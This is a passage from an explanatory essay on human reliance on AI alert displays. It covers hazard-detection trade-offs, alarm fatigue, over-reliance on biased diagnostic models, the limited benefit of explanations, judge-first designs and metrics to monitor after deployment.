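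A display may cause operators to miss more of the hazards it leaves unmarked, even as their overall results improve. This harm appears only when someone counts the unmarked hazards separately. Eye tracking may give an earlier sign. In a small pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, prompts measurably changed how long radiologists spent on chest X-rays and how much of the lungs their gaze covered.

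Better placement of the symbols may help a little. In the 1998 experiment, people found more of the nuclear devices near soldiers when the display fixed its symbols to the scene instead of to one spot on the screen, though the result was borderline. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people detected more of the unexpected targets when the markers were only partly reliable, perhaps because they kept looking around. Nobody should make a display less accurate for this reason, but training could include hazards that the display misses, so operators learn early that an unmarked road may still be dangerous.

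### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose operators detect 60% of hazards without a display. The display raises this to 85% for the hazards that the model flags, but lowers it to 40% for the others. If *f* is the share of hazards that the model flags, overall detection with the display is

0.85*f* + 0.40(1 − *f*) = 0.40 + 0.45*f*

This is more than 0.60 only if *f* is more than 0.20/0.45, or about 44%. If the model flags 30% of hazards, overall detection falls to 53.5%, and if it flags 80%, detection rises to 76%. More generally, the display helps if

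*f* > loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the improvement on flagged hazards (25 points here) and the loss is the decline on the others (20 points).

In practice, the loss may depend on *f*. A driver whose display catches 95% of hazards has less reason to keep looking for them herself than one whose display catches half, so a better model could make her more likely to miss the hazards it doesn't catch. A team therefore can't assume that the gain and loss it measures with an early model will stay the same for later ones.

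The calculation also treats all hazards as equally serious. Suppose that out of 100 hazards, the model flags 80 that are common and minor but none of the 20 that are rare and severe. The numbers of missed hazards would be:

| | Minor, flagged | Severe, not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| With the display | 12 | 12 | 24 |

With the display, operators miss far fewer hazards overall. Minor misses fall from 32 to 12, but severe misses rise from 8 to 12. If a severe miss does ten times as much harm as a minor one, total harm rises from 32 + 80 = 112 to 12 + 120 = 132. The display does more harm than good whenever a severe miss is more than five times as harmful as a minor one, because it prevents 20 minor misses but adds four severe ones.

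This pattern is quite likely with learned models, because they have fewer examples of rare hazards to learn from, and sparse autoencoders also tend to miss rare features. A team that reports a single detection rate for all hazards can easily overlook the problem.

### Alerts that are nearly always false

In the example of the icy junction, with ice on one approach in 100, about 15% of the alarms were correct. The share is far lower for rarer hazards. If a hazard is present in one case in 1,000, and the model still detects 90% of hazards and raises false alarms in 5% of safe cases, 1,000 cases will produce on average 0.9 true alerts and about 50 false ones (999 × 0.05). An operator who dismisses every alert without looking will then be right about 98% of the time.

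Better sensitivity would hardly change this. Even if the model caught every hazard, only one alert in 51 would be true. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. Cutting it from 5% to about 0.09% would make half of the alerts true.

Operators especially need help with rare hazards. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an earlier experiment in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. So as a hazard becomes rarer, people are more likely to overlook it, and a smaller share of the alerts about it are true.

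*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues looked for it in a 2015 study by filming nurses at work in a children's hospital. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay, but the delay is what we would expect if nurses had learned that most alarms don't matter.

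Learned models have the same problem in hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model would have raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. That is much better than one in 56, but staff would still have to check many false alerts from a model that misses most cases.

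Designers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more hazards. They can also require a second check before an alert reaches the operator. If the second check has the same error rates as the model and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it cuts the 50 false alerts to 2.5 and the 0.9 true ones to 0.81, so about one alert in four is true. However, two detectors often make the same mistakes. Two networks trained on the same photographs may both mistake wet leaves for ice, whereas a road thermometer would not.

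Alerts can also be graded. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites research in which alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than on/off alarms, and research in which graded certainty made no difference to how well people used an aid. Grading probably helps most when operators can respond differently at each level, such as by easing off the accelerator for a possible patch of ice and braking for a likely one.

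### Explanations that fail to expose a faulty model

Operators who trust a display too little ignore its alerts, while those who trust it too much follow it even when it is wrong, a problem called over-reliance. Warden describes a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which people accepted an incorrectly marked object as the target 40% of the time. Warden's own participants also made many more errors when the markers were wrong. Driving studies suggest that drivers' trust in a display can grow even when their awareness does not improve.

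One proposed remedy is to explain the model's advice, so that operators can recognise bad reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. Each clinician then received advice on six more patients, three times from a standard model and three times from one with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

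| Source of advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations did not reliably reduce the loss. The estimated benefit of the explanations was 2.3 points, with a plausible range from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

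The explanations made the bias visible. For example, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The display showed clinicians this shortcut, but they still followed the advice. To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the advice may be worthless, and make the diagnosis without it. Many people will do none of this if the advice sounds plausible.

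Heat maps have also added little to advice from a good model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

Written explanations initially look more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. Some worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more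 accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis alone.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their other results cast doubt on this. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%), so the radiologists had better advice to follow. When the researchers compared only cases in which the advice was equally good or bad in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That comparison left out many of the cases in which the AI made the most difference, so the reasoning may still have helped.

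The most direct evidence is how often radiologists followed wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own 80.0% of the time. Perhaps radiologists who see a list assume that the AI has already considered the alternatives. But the AI was wrong about different patients in each format, and about only four to seven of them, so these percentages could depend heavily on particular cases.

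Explanations can help when operators can check them. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. They decided faster and more accurately when the display showed how the aid had calculated its advice. They could compare these calculations with facts on the screen, such as fuel use and rain along the route, whereas a clinician can't check a heat map this way. However, the paper also cites earlier experiments with similar displays in which extra information made people more willing to agree with the aid, whether or not it was right.

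Telling people how reliable an aid is does not necessarily help either. The same students gained nothing overall from learning whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice. Kunar and colleagues had 645 people look for cancers in mammograms, and told some of them in advance that the aid's boxes would correctly mark 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. Those people missed just as many cancers as the others. They also raised more false alarms at 33% and 67%, while at 83% the information made no difference.

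That result suggests that honest accuracy figures may not correct over-reliance, as people may take "67%" as a recommendation. Plain warnings seem to work better, since Kunar and Watson found that describing the software as fallible helped people detect cancers. However, the participants in these mammogram experiments were not radiologists, who may respond differently to both kinds of message.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a simple test of whether people weigh explanations at all. For 10 cases, researchers shuffled the reasons behind the AI's recommended doses, had experts confirm that the results made no medical sense, and showed them to clinicians without warning. If operators respond to nonsense as they do to real reasons, the explanations probably aren't influencing their decisions. Such a test belongs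 in a simulator or on past cases, where it can't harm anyone.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Operators can form their own view before they see the model's. Kunar tested this with 20 students who had been briefly taught what cancers look like. They searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software drew a box in the right place for 60 of these cancers, in the wrong place for 20, and drew no box for the other 20. In one condition, the box appeared with the image. In the other, the students answered before seeing the box and could then change their answer.

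Judging first reduced the share of missed cancers from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. However, *d*′, which measures how well people tell cancers from harmless tissue, did not change detectably, so part of the gain may come from people being more willing to report a cancer.

The remedy also had drawbacks. When the box was right, the students missed 11% of the cancers if they had judged first and 6% if they had not. Kunar suggests that some people stuck to their first answer. The second look also added about half a second to the 1.3 seconds for the first, an increase of about 40%, and a radiologist's second look would take longer.

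Some researchers worry that people will search carelessly if they know the software will check their work. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image on a first look when prompts would follow than when there would be none. Her own results suggest that showing prompts after a first look can still work better than showing them immediately. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires radiologists to read a mammogram without the prompts before using them.

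Making the prompts optional worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the box after giving their first answer, and did so on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the box always appeared with the image, but raised fewer false alarms (17%, compared with 30%). Huang and colleagues report that explanations are particularly effective when users ask for them or when a system does something unexpected. Both findings can be true, because an explanation may help those who request it even if most people never do.

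Asking for a judgement first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Another is a delay before the advice appears. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that these designs can reduce over-reliance. But in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that chooses displays by staff preference may therefore choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

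Asking operators for their own verdict before they see the display suits radiologists, and overseers who review an AI agent's work afterwards. A driver can't give a verdict on the road before the ice warning appears, so she would do better to practise beforehand with a display that is sometimes wrong.

### What to monitor after deployment

Roads, patients and models all change after the last test, so the people responsible for a display should keep checking at least these things:

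- **Misses on unflagged events.** Reviewers should check a random sample of the cases that the model passed, and trace every serious incident back to see what the display showed. If they find no misses in 300 sampled cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Planted cases give answers sooner. Kunar describes a study in which researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into routine reading, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time.
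- **True alerts and response times.** If the share of true alerts is falling or operators are taking longer to respond, alarm fatigue may be setting in.
- **Override rates, split by whether the advice was right.** Suppose a model gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 100 of them wrong, and operators override 100. That looks ideal, but if they chose at random, they rejected 90 good pieces of advice and accepted 90 bad ones.
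- **Drift in the model's features.** Engineers can run the same reference images through every new version of the model, to check that the ice feature still becomes active on the icy roads and not on the others. If the feature becomes active more often in ordinary use while the weather stays the same, someone may have changed a camera.
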